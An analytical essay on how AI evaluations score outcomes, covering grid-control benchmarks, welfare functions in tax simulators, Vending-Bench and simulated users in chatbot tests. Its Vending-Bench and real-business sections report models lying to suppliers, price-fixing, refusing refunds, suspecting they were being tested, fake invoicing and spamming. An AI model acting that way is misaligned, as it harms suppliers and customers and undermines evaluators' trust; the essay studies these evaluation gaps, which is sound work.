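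The newest of these benchmarks, *FLARE* (2026), tests language models on restoring power to a *feeder*, a local line that supplies customers from a substation. It tested five open models, all small by current standards. Changing the grid's layout, local generation or demand had no consistent effect on the quality of their decisions. Removing their memory of earlier steps made the smallest model much worse but hardly affected the others. *FLARE* reports how many customers got their power back, which is closer to what people care about than megawatts are.

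| Benchmark | What it records | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| L2RPN 2020 | Time to the first lost load, energy losses, redispatch costs, all demand after a blackout | Who lost power, how long each outage lasted, emissions |
| RL2Grid | Survival time, overloads, costs, whether generation fell short | The size and place of a shortfall |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | Overloaded lines, parts of the grid that become cut off | Low voltage, who was affected |
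| FLARE | Customers restored, unsafe proposals, how far decisions fell short of the best | Which customers got power back |

### A simplification that hides low voltage

Builders also have to choose how to represent the flow of power. Grids use alternating current (AC), in which the voltage rises and falls in a regular wave. For a line without resistance, the power that flows from one end to the other is

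P = (V₁ × V₂ / x) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where *V₁* and *V₂* are the voltages at the two ends, *θ₁* and *θ₂* give the timing of the wave at each end, and *x* measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current.

Many simulators use a simpler version, the *DC approximation*. It assumes that lines have no resistance, that every voltage equals its normal value of 1, and that the difference in timing is small enough for the sine to be almost equal to the angle. The equation then becomes

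P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

This model is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly for thousands of cases. But it fixes every voltage at 1, so it can never show a voltage that is too low. Operators usually try to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05, the range given in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026).

An invented town shows how much this can matter. A single long line with a limit of 150 MW supplies it. The example takes *x* as 0.5 when power is in units of 100 MW, and ignores reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing any work. The AC equations then give the voltage in the town as

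V² = (1 + √(1 − 4x²P²)) / 2

| Town's demand | Share of line limit (DC) | Voltage (DC) | Voltage (AC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 40% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 80 MW | 53% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 MW | 67% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 110 MW | 73% | 1.00 | None: the line can't supply this much |

At 110 MW, the line still has plenty of spare capacity in the DC model, but the town's supply has already collapsed in the AC model. Low voltage can stall the motors in fridges and water pumps well before the supply collapses. The people most exposed tend to live at the far end of long lines, often in the countryside.

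Mylonas and colleagues use the DC approximation, which is a reasonable choice for ranking overloads across 1,035 pairs of failures. They state that their test leaves out voltage limits and can't replace an AC study. Grid2Op and *FLARE* use AC equations, but more accurate equations aren't enough if the scoring ignores their results. For example, the L2RPN cost formula has no term for low voltage.

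### Putting a price on lost supply

The factor β in the competition rules is a crude version of what economists call the *value of lost load*, the price they put on a unit of electricity that customers wanted and did not get. It is normally far higher than the market price. Economists estimate it in three main ways:

- They ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage. If households would pay $12 on average to avoid losing power for an hour in which they would have used 1.2 kWh, the value is $10 per kWh, or $10,000 per MWh.
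- They divide what a business produces by the electricity it uses. A factory that adds $50,000 of value with 10 MWh gives $5,000 per MWh.
- They look at what people spend on batteries and backup generators.

All three methods involve value judgments. A poor family may offer to pay less than a rich one to avoid the same cold night because it has less money. Dividing economic output by electricity use works for a factory but is little help for a retired person's home.

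The price of undelivered electricity also has to exceed the cost of the alternatives. Redispatching costs 2*p* per unit in the 2020 rules, so with any β below 2, leaving a customer without a unit of electricity would be cheaper than redispatching one. The published code has no β and charges the running cost of the most expensive generator, while Serré and colleagues use the current market price. Controllers don't exploit these low prices because losing one load ends the run and incurs the charge for the whole grid.

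Even a well-estimated price doesn't reflect how an outage is distributed. Suppose a grid fails to supply 100 MWh. At $10,000 per MWh, the outage costs $1 million whether 100,000 homes lose 1 kWh each or 2,000 homes lose 50 kWh each. The average US home uses about 11 MWh a year, or 1.25 kWh an hour, so the 100,000 homes would lose power for 48 minutes and the 2,000 homes for 40 hours. Someone who depends on an oxygen machine could get through 48 minutes on a battery, but probably not 40 hours.

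An evaluator can make the price of each lost kWh rise with the length of the outage. If the first 10 kWh that a home loses cost $10 each and the rest cost $20 each, the short outages still cost $1 million in total, but the long ones cost $1.8 million. The totals now differ, but the loss to the man with the oxygen machine is still priced the same way as his neighbours' losses. Giving his loss more weight requires a function that compares different people's losses, and economic simulators often include such a function.

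### Who lost power in Texas

Real outages can be very uneven. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, and The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that the blackouts stretched from hours to days. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from NCDP, a disaster research centre at Columbia University, describes a study in which 47 per cent of people in areas with a high share of minority residents had a blackout, compared with 10 or 11 per cent in mostly white areas. Later analysis of satellite images of the state's lights at night found a smaller gap, with minority areas 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power.

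According to NCDP, neither closeness to critical infrastructure nor income explained the gap. Closeness would have been an innocent explanation, because utilities try not to cut lines that feed hospitals, so people who live near one keep their power too.

Surveys can show how long outages lasted for different people. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 753 Texans and found longer outages among Black residents, renters and people with children. Flores, McBrien and colleagues (2022) compared counties and found differences by race and ethnicity but not by medical vulnerability. But a Texas county can contain millions of people, so comparing counties could easily miss a few thousand who rely on medical equipment at home.

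These studies show that a total in megawatt-hours would have left out a large part of what happened, though none of them shows that anybody chose to cut off minority districts.

### Sharing the cuts more fairly

Operators sometimes cut off some customers on purpose to save the rest of the grid, which engineers call *load shedding*. The usual calculation looks for the smallest total cut. Several researchers have added fairness to it:

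- *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) measures inequality between places with a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Without this term, a few places bore much more of the risk when a generator failed.
- *Fairly Extreme* (2023) adds fairness as a limit that every plan must respect, which lets an operator tighten the limit and see what it costs.
- *Sharing the Load* (2022) deals with power cuts that prevent wildfires. It takes account of who lost power on earlier days, and lets the risk of fire rise only slightly above the level without fairness.

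A fairness limit only rules out plans, so it can never make the smallest possible cut smaller. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* concludes that fairness may "marginally increase the total load curtailed". The size of the increase depends on the grid. Suppose a line is 10 MW over its limit. Each megawatt cut in East Town relieves the line by 1 MW, but each megawatt cut in West Town relieves it by only 0.8 MW, because some of West Town's power arrives by another route. The smallest cut that works is 10 MW in East Town. Cutting 5.6 MW in each town also works, but cuts 11 per cent more power in total. If each megawatt cut in West Town relieved the line by only 0.2 MW, an equal cut would take 67 per cent more than the smallest one, and many people would reasonably reject it.

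Operators may also be able to rotate the outage among the streets of East Town. If each street affects the line equally, this replaces one long outage with many short ones without cutting more power in total.

### The operators' reply

Grid operators can argue that keeping the whole grid up protects everyone. A total blackout stops hospitals, water pumps and home ventilators in every district at once, and restarting the grid can take days. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) finds that the choice of where to cut power can be biased, but it accepts that load shedding prevents collapse. TXSES's *Winter Storm Uri* (2021) says the Texas grid "faced total failure" in 2021, so the cuts there probably spared many people a worse outage.

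This is a good argument for cutting enough load quickly, but it gives no reason to cut one town's load rather than the other's, since both plans for East Town and West Town would save the line. An operator with only minutes to act can't find out who has an oxygen machine, but the utility can decide the order of the cuts months in advance.

The L2RPN score is a poor measure even of how well a controller keeps the grid up. Suppose a grid has a demand of 1,000 MW and 100 hours left in the week. A cautious controller cuts off 10 MW for two hours, which leaves 20 MWh unsupplied. A reckless one cuts off nobody but accepts a 20 per cent chance of a total blackout for the remaining 100 hours, which leaves 20,000 MWh unsupplied on average. Under the competition rules, the cautious controller's cut ends the run, so it is scored as if all 100,000 MWh went unsupplied. The reckless controller is scored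 on an average of 20,000 MWh and wins, although on average it leaves a thousand times as much demand unmet.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, version 1.11.0 lets evaluators continue a run after the controller disconnects a load, although the option is off by default. Anyone who turns it on should also raise the price of lost supply, or controllers may learn to cut people off to save money. The scoring program already reads the demand at each load before summing it, so reporting the unsupplied energy and longest outage at each load would take little extra work. The evaluator would still have to decide whom each load serves, because the competition's grid was synthetic and nobody had decided which loads contained a hospital or a street of electrically heated flats.

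## Choosing how outcomes are added up: economic simulators

An evaluator who wants an outage to count for more when it hits a man on an oxygen machine has to compare one person's loss with another's. Economists do this with a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines what happens to each person into a single number. Ranking policies in an economic simulator requires one, because almost any tax or price change leaves some people richer and others poorer.

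### Four people and two policies

Suppose a simulated town has four residents. Policy A gives each of them an income of $10,000 a year. Policy B gives them $4,000, $12,000, $20,000 and $24,000. Which policy is better depends on how the evaluator adds up the incomes.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the incomes | 40 | 60 | B |
| Add the logarithms of the incomes | 9.2 | 10.0 | B |
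| Multiply equality by total income | 40 | 37.3 | A |
| Take the lowest income | 10 | 4 | A |

Under the first rule, a dollar is worth the same whoever gets it. Under the second, equal percentage changes count equally, so raising the poorest person from 4 to 8 is worth as much as raising someone else from 12 to 24. Under the fourth, only the worst-off person's outcome counts.

The third rule comes from a well-known tax simulation built mainly at the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, define equality as

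equality = 1 − N / (N − 1) × Gini

where *N* is the number of people and the Gini coefficient is the measure of inequality that some load-shedding researchers also use. To find it for policy B, take the gap between every pair of incomes. The six gaps are 8, 16, 20, 8, 12 and 4, which add up to 68. Dividing by the number of people times their total income, 4 × 60, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.283. Equality is then 1 − 4/3 × 0.283, or 0.622, and multiplying by 60 gives 37.3.

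The factor N / (N − 1) makes equality exactly zero when one person has everything. With four people, leaving it out changes the winner from policy A to policy B, which then scores 43.

It also gives no weight to the richest person's income, which few readers would guess from the words "equality times productivity". If the richest person earns another $1,000, total income rises by 1, but so does the gap between her and each of the other three, and the two effects cancel exactly. Policy B would still score 37.3 if her income fell from 24 to 20. The product is a weighted sum in which the four incomes count 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 times, from poorest to richest, and the richest person's weight is zero however many people there are.

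Someone who prefers the plain sum can point out that B produces enough to give everyone 15, which would leave all four better off than under A. But policy B doesn't include the transfers needed to do that, and without them the poorest person has 4.

### A fifth person

All four rules take the list of people as given. Suppose the policies also affect someone outside the town. That person could be someone downstream who lives off fishing and has 10 under A but 4 under B, because B pollutes the river. It could also be a seasonal worker from the next valley who has 2 under A and 12 under B, because B creates jobs.

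| Rule | Four residents | With the widow | With the seasonal worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B (60 to 40) | B (64 to 50) | B (72 to 42) |
| Sum of logarithms | B (10.0 to 9.2) | A (11.5 to 11.4) | B (12.5 to 9.9) |
| Equality times total | A (40 to 37.3) | A (50 to 36) | B (48 to 34) |
| Lowest income | A (10 to 4) | A (10 to 4) | B (4 to 2) |

The rules are evenly split between A and B at first. Adding the widow makes three of the four favor A, and adding the worker makes all four favor B. Trying several welfare functions is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator can still get the wrong answer if the simulation omits somebody the policy affects.

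### The AI Economist

In the AI Economist, the system under test is a *planner*, a neural network that sets income tax rates. The simulated agents are workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses on a small grid. Each house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulator divides the revenue equally among the workers.

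Both sides learn by trial and error. The workers try to maximize a quantity called *utility*, which Zheng and colleagues assume has the form

u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here *C* is the number of coins a worker holds and *L* is the labour she has done. The number *η* controls how fast extra money loses its value. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.23, so an extra coin is worth about 35 per cent as much to someone with 1,000 coins as to someone with 10. If utility were logarithmic, the figure would be 1 per cent, and a planner designed to raise utility would have much more reason to redistribute.

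They trained the planner on two objectives. One was equality times productivity, with productivity defined as total income. They call the other "utilitarian", although it weights each worker's utility by one divided by the coins she holds. Under policy B, the poorest of the four residents would get 59 per cent of the weight. If we keep the same *η* and ignore labour, A scores higher than B on this objective, by 6.3 to 5.7, but B scores higher on the unweighted sum of the same utilities, by 35.4 to 25.4.

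They compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez tax rate at income *z* is

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

*G* is the weight that the planner gives to people earning more than *z*, *a* describes how incomes are spread above *z*, and *e*, the *elasticity*, measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If *a* is 2, *G* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.87, the tax rate is 26 per cent. Raising only *e*, to 3, lowers the rate to 9 per cent, while raising only *G*, to 0.8, lowers it to 10 per cent. Economists can estimate *e* from data, but *G* is a value judgment, and in this example changing it affects the rate about as much.

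The planner and the formula gave nearly the same taxes in a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, but the planner did better in the grid world.

| Workers | Lead over Saez, "utilitarian" | Lead over Saez, equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | over 2% | 8.6% |

One reason for the lead is that workers affect each other. When the best builder pays more tax, she buys less wood and stone, so the poorest workers, who sell them to her, earn less. The Saez formula does not account for this. Zheng and colleagues tested it fairly in one respect, since they tried many elasticities and kept the one that worked best. But Saez derived the formula to maximize a weighted sum of utilities, and the larger leads in the right-hand column are on a measure it was not designed to maximize.

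The choice of objective also changed how the older tax systems ranked. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on the "utilitarian" objective, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The objective also mattered when real people took part. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the project, reported that the AI's taxes led the baselines by 16 per cent in simulation. In its experiments with paid online participants, the AI's taxes kept their advantage over the Saez taxes on welfare weighted towards the poor, but did only about as well on equality and productivity.

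A good deal of ordinary economic life is missing from the grid:

- Every worker pays the same labour cost for the same action, so nobody is disabled, ill or old.
- Skills never change, so nobody can go to school.
- Tax revenue goes straight back to the workers, so it can't pay for a hospital or a pension.
- The economy is closed, so a policy can't affect a widow downstream or a worker from the next valley.
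- Nobody lives in the houses.

Zheng and colleagues state that their conclusions don't apply to any real economy, and they ask future designers to represent different parts of society. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions, as the four-person example suggests, that the planner's ranking depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that people can respond only in the ways the simulator includes. A real builder might instead hide her income or move abroad.

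### Language models as taxpayers

In 2025, researchers began to replace the grid workers with language models that play people. *LLM Economist* (2025) puts hundreds of these personas in a simulated society, where another language model acts as the planner and adjusts tax rates based on US federal brackets. The paper presents the simulation as a place to audit tax policy before anyone uses similar algorithms in the real world, which makes it a safety evaluation in the sense used here. Its planner reached about the same social welfare as the Saez taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez taxes and two other systems by raising equality without losing much productivity.

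These two results don't contradict each other, because the simulated people, the economies and the measures of success all differed. The main novelty is the personas. A grid worker has only a position, a skill level and some coins, whereas a designer can describe a persona in a sentence as a carer or a pensioner. That description may not be enough to make the persona behave like one, since the simulated people in Ferencz and colleagues' epidemic study hardly changed their behaviour when told which country they lived in. The designer also still has to choose the welfare function. *TaxAgent* evaluates its planner on equality and productivity, the two quantities in the older objective, so if its population included a pensioner, her income would count but her health and loneliness would not.

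### When the score is one bank balance

Evaluators also test AI agents in simulated businesses, usually with the simplest possible welfare function. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a test in which a language model runs a vending machine. The main aim was to see whether models could stay coherent over a long job, and every model tested at the time lost coherence in some runs. The test also measures whether a model can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical disaster scenarios.

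The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

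As a welfare function, this score gives the owner of the machine a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. If we scored the four-person town the same way, by the income of the richest resident alone, policy B would win 24 to 10.

The balance doesn't show how a model earned its money, so Andon Labs also reads the *transcripts*, the records of each model's reasoning, notes and emails. The next table lists the average balances alongside conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

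| Model | Average balance | Conduct found in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a policy, refused most refunds |
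| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Several of these harms raise the score. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. On an order of 500 cans, the lie would save the model $175, which would be scored as good management.

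Price fixing works in a similar way. If two machines sell 1,000 cans between them at $2.00, then agree to charge $2.50 and sell just as many, customers pay an extra $500 and the machines' combined scored balance rises by $500. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 at one point recognized that price fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Some of those breaches may have helped customers, because ending a price truce usually lowers prices, so the same breach could count as a broken promise and still reduce harm to customers.

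Refunds barely affect the balance. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 in total over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game. In the single-player test, the leaderboard's margin for Opus 5's average is ±$2,094, so nobody could detect the refused refunds by comparing balances. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. That was a reasonable reading of the simulator. Andon Labs writes that sales depend on factors such as price, season, weather and the day of the week, and doesn't mention how the machine treated earlier customers. Complaints to management got only an automatic reply.

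A more realistic simulator might make angry customers stay away. Refusing refunds would then lower the balance, but only by the profit that the owner lost. If a tourist lost $3 to a jammed machine and was never going to come back, that loss would still not lower the balance.

### What reading the transcripts can and can't establish

The transcripts contain far more information than the score, and without them nobody would know about the invented quotes. But one run produces between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so six runs of one model produce at least 18,000. Readers will find some harms more easily than others, and a list of striking quotations doesn't show how often a model behaved that way. Andon Labs does count some behaviors. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

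Counting lies also requires defining them. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This is a fair test of honesty, but an evaluator interested in harm to suppliers should count both lies and errors, since a supplier who cuts her price over a careless error loses as much as one who does so over a lie.

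Honest models sometimes earn less, but not always. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and made less money, and Opus 5.5 gave up collusion and earned less than Opus 5. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them without lying, so a reader can't infer a model's conduct from its balance.

In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to an Andon Labs post relayed in November 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected throughout the year that it was in a test, and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. If a model believes that its customers are fictional, its treatment of them, good or bad, is weaker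 evidence of how it would treat real ones.

### Counting both sides of a market

A simulator's results can include outcomes for the other parties. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then trade. The researchers used it to measure the economic welfare the market creates and the agents' vulnerability to manipulation and bias.

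That improves on using one bank balance, mainly because it measures manipulation separately, which a total for both sides can hide. Suppose a meal is worth $30 to a customer and costs a restaurant $12 to make, so any sale creates $18 of value. At a price of $18, the customer gains $12 and the restaurant gains $6. If the restaurant's agent misleads the customer's agent into paying $29, the customer gains $1 and the restaurant gains $17, but the total is still $18.

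### One score or several

Evaluators have good reasons to publish one number. It lets readers compare dozens of models at a glance and leaves evaluators no discretion after the runs end. Someone who reads 18,000 messages before deciding which misdeeds matter could unintentionally go easier on a model she likes. Andon Labs says it simplified the scoring to make the models' objective unambiguous. The balance may well be an adequate measure of whether a model can manage a long task.

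Including the harms in that number would be awkward, because if each lie cost a model $100, lying would be worthwhile whenever it saved more than $100. The evaluator would have written another misweighted reward.

Even a score based only on money requires a choice about how to combine runs. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lets readers switch between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which ranks models the same way as the sum of logarithms. Suppose one model ends all six runs with $8,000, and another ends five with $15,000 and one with $100. The second model has the higher arithmetic mean (about $12,500 versus $8,000), but the first has the higher geometric mean ($8,000 versus about $6,500). A shopkeeper who can afford only one machine might prefer the steadier model.

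The alternative is to report several outcomes side by side. This need not bring back discretion, because an evaluator can define every column before the first run. For a vending machine, she might choose these:

| Who could lose | What to report beside the balance |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | False prices in the model's emails, checked against its purchase records; goods received but not paid for |
| Customers | The share of valid refund requests that the model paid |
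| Customers of every machine | Messages between rivals that propose a common price; average prices with and without such messages |
| Rivals | Promises to other models that it broke |

Reporting outcomes in separate columns can distinguish models that a money score ranks as equal. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with real computers and real money in which seven models each received $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue, but their behavior differed. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did. Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse had slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The testers voided the invoices at once and put the invoices, the spam and the lack of revenue together in their headline.

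A money score can also reward doing nothing useful. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, another test with real businesses, ranks them by profit. On its page in December 2026, five businesses run by OpenAI's models had made no sales and lost an average of about $89 each. Five run by Anthropic's models had made 11 sales and lost an average of about $203 each. The first group did better on profit, although only the second had served any customers.

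When results are reported in several columns, readers must weigh them themselves, though this often takes little effort. GPT-6 Astra earned more than GPT-6 Sol and lied less, so it is better on those two columns whatever weight a reader gives to honesty. The choice is harder when one model earns more and another treats people better. An evaluator who still needs a ranking can set limits in advance, for example by excluding models that paid less than 90 per cent of valid refund requests and ranking the rest by money earned. Claude Opus 5, which paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, would probably be excluded, and a model that earned less could take its place.

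## Choosing simulated users when the system tested is a language model

The suppliers who haggle with a model in Vending-Bench are simulated, and so are the people in many tests of chatbots and customer-service assistants. A second language model usually plays them. The evaluator gives it a written role, with a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality. It then exchanges messages with the system under test until it ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a length limit. A program or a third language model then scores the record.

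Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some tests would be wrong to run on them. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how chatbots treat users with mental health problems, gives both reasons for simulating those users. It would be wrong, for example, to let a chatbot talk someone deeper into a delusion so that a company can measure how often this happens.

Whoever writes the role makes several choices, often by leaving the default in place.

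| Choice | Common default | What the default can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which model plays the user | One popular model | Failures that appear only with another way of writing |
| Persona and dialect | None, which tends to produce polite standard English | Worse service for people who write differently |
| Patience | Keeps going until the task is done | People who give up or get angry |
| Knowledge | Has every order number ready | Mistakes that start from a missing or wrong detail |

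A single trait of a simulated user can determine whether a harm appears in testing. *SIM-UT* (2026) connected simulated patients to medical triage chatbots through WhatsApp. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, but withdrew its advice after the patient played the symptom down without adding any medical information. A simulated patient who always followed advice would not have exposed this failure.

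### Simulated customers compared with real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks. The tasks came from the benchmark's online shop, where a customer asks an assistant to change, return or exchange orders. An attempt succeeds only if the shop's database ends up exactly as the task requires and the assistant has given the customer all the information requested. The assistant was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

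The first experiment changed only the model that played the customer and used all 115 retail tasks. The assistant succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies tested the same assistant with different simulated customers, one could report a success rate almost nine percentage points higher.

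To compare simulated users with people, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants in the other three countries were all between 18 and 34.

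| Who played the customer | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | – |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The *calibration error* measures how badly success with simulated users predicts success with real ones:

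ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. An invented example with three levels shows why the average success rate is not enough.

| Level | Share of conversations | Simulated users | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
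| Medium | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 70% | 20 |

The calibration error is 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 20, or 12 points, but comparing the averages would not reveal it because both columns average 50 per cent. Similarly, the average for speakers of Standard American English was within a point of GPT-4o's, although the calibration error was 11.7 points.

Errors can also cancel between groups. If the assistant succeeds 50 per cent of the time with simulated users, 60 per cent with one group of people and 40 per cent with another group of the same size, the overall error is zero, even though the simulation is wrong by 10 percentage points for each group. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the error for each group separately.

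Some of the error in the study would have appeared even with perfect simulated users. Forty people doing four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per level. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, chance alone puts the measured rate about 8 points off on average. Sorting tasks into levels by five trial runs adds more error. A task that GPT-4o completes one time in five has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks at the "0 per cent" level were probably easier than that. This may partly explain why simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where US participants succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time.

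The gap between dialects is harder to attribute to differences in tasks, because both groups' tasks came from the same set of 18. It remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, while the differences between countries did not. But all the White participants spoke one dialect and all the Black participants spoke the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the two groups.

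Conversations with people and with simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated users. They blamed the assistant alone for 24 per cent of the failures with people and 49 per cent of those with simulated users. An engineer who saw only the simulated failures would work on how the assistant carries out requests, when the larger problem was that customers were ambiguous or misunderstood something. However, the people in the study were acting as customers with imaginary purchases, and may have been less careful than people returning their own.

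The study covers one assistant and one kind of task, in English, and much stronger models now exist. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 and over had 22. The study is good evidence that simulated users can misrepresent some groups more than others, but evaluators shouldn't apply its exact figures to a current model.

### Attempts to confirm and repair this

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 31 simulated users and GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8 per cent. These models were politer than people, gave more details at once and seldom complained, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

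Three separate groups of people did the same tasks, and the calibration error when one group was used to predict another was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error was encouragingly close, at 9.6, although the newer GPT-5.1's was 17.2. An evaluator who needs only a success rate may therefore do well with the right simulated user, at least for the mostly English-speaking US population in the study. But the success rate was a poor guide to what customers thought. In 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program scored as failures, the person playing the customer considered the task a success.

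Rewriting the simulated user's role is the easiest fix, but its results are mixed. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell by between four and six points for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans raised theirs by 8.6. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings, the error rose from 18 to 29 points.

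Other researchers train models to play users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which user models trained on real conversations made assistants score lower, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulated users had concealed the assistants' weaknesses. But a low score doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. Zhou and colleagues also got low success rates with four specialized user models, and attribute them to the models' trouble following a complicated role. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

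*MIMESIS* (2026) has the best result so far. Its small trained model had a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the user. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) bases each simulated user on a real one and checks whether the same kinds of failure occur. Basing simulated users on real ones worked best of the methods tested when GPT or Gemini played the user, but with Llama, giving the model no information about the person came closest to the human success rate.

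Persona-based users are easier to build than to validate. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested whether models act in line with a written profile, for example when using a website, and the best model did so fully in up to 84.7 per cent of cases. It concludes that faithful simulation is already attainable. But a model can follow a profile perfectly even if the profile is a caricature. *MatrAIx* (2026), which draws simulated users from a population according to a stated sampling plan, warns that plausible answers don't show that a simulator behaves like a person. *PersonaEval* (2026) leaves calibration against human data to future work.

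*Back in Style* (2026) suggests replacing labels such as "elderly" or "impatient" with rates of specific writing habits. An evaluator can then count those habits to check whether the simulated user matched the rates, although the study found that matching them didn't always make the user sound natural. To set rates for AAVE speakers over 55, the evaluator would still need conversations with enough of them, for the same reason that the robot test needed a separate batch of wheelchair users.

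### What safety reports say about their simulated users

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. It describes these users as "realistic, yet adversarial" and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Its section on the tests doesn't name the model that plays the users, describe their ages or dialects, or compare them with real people.

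The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. If every conversation contained 50 assistant messages, one of which encouraged self-harm, the score would be 98 per cent. Reporting the share of conversations with at least one violation would show that every user had received a harmful message.

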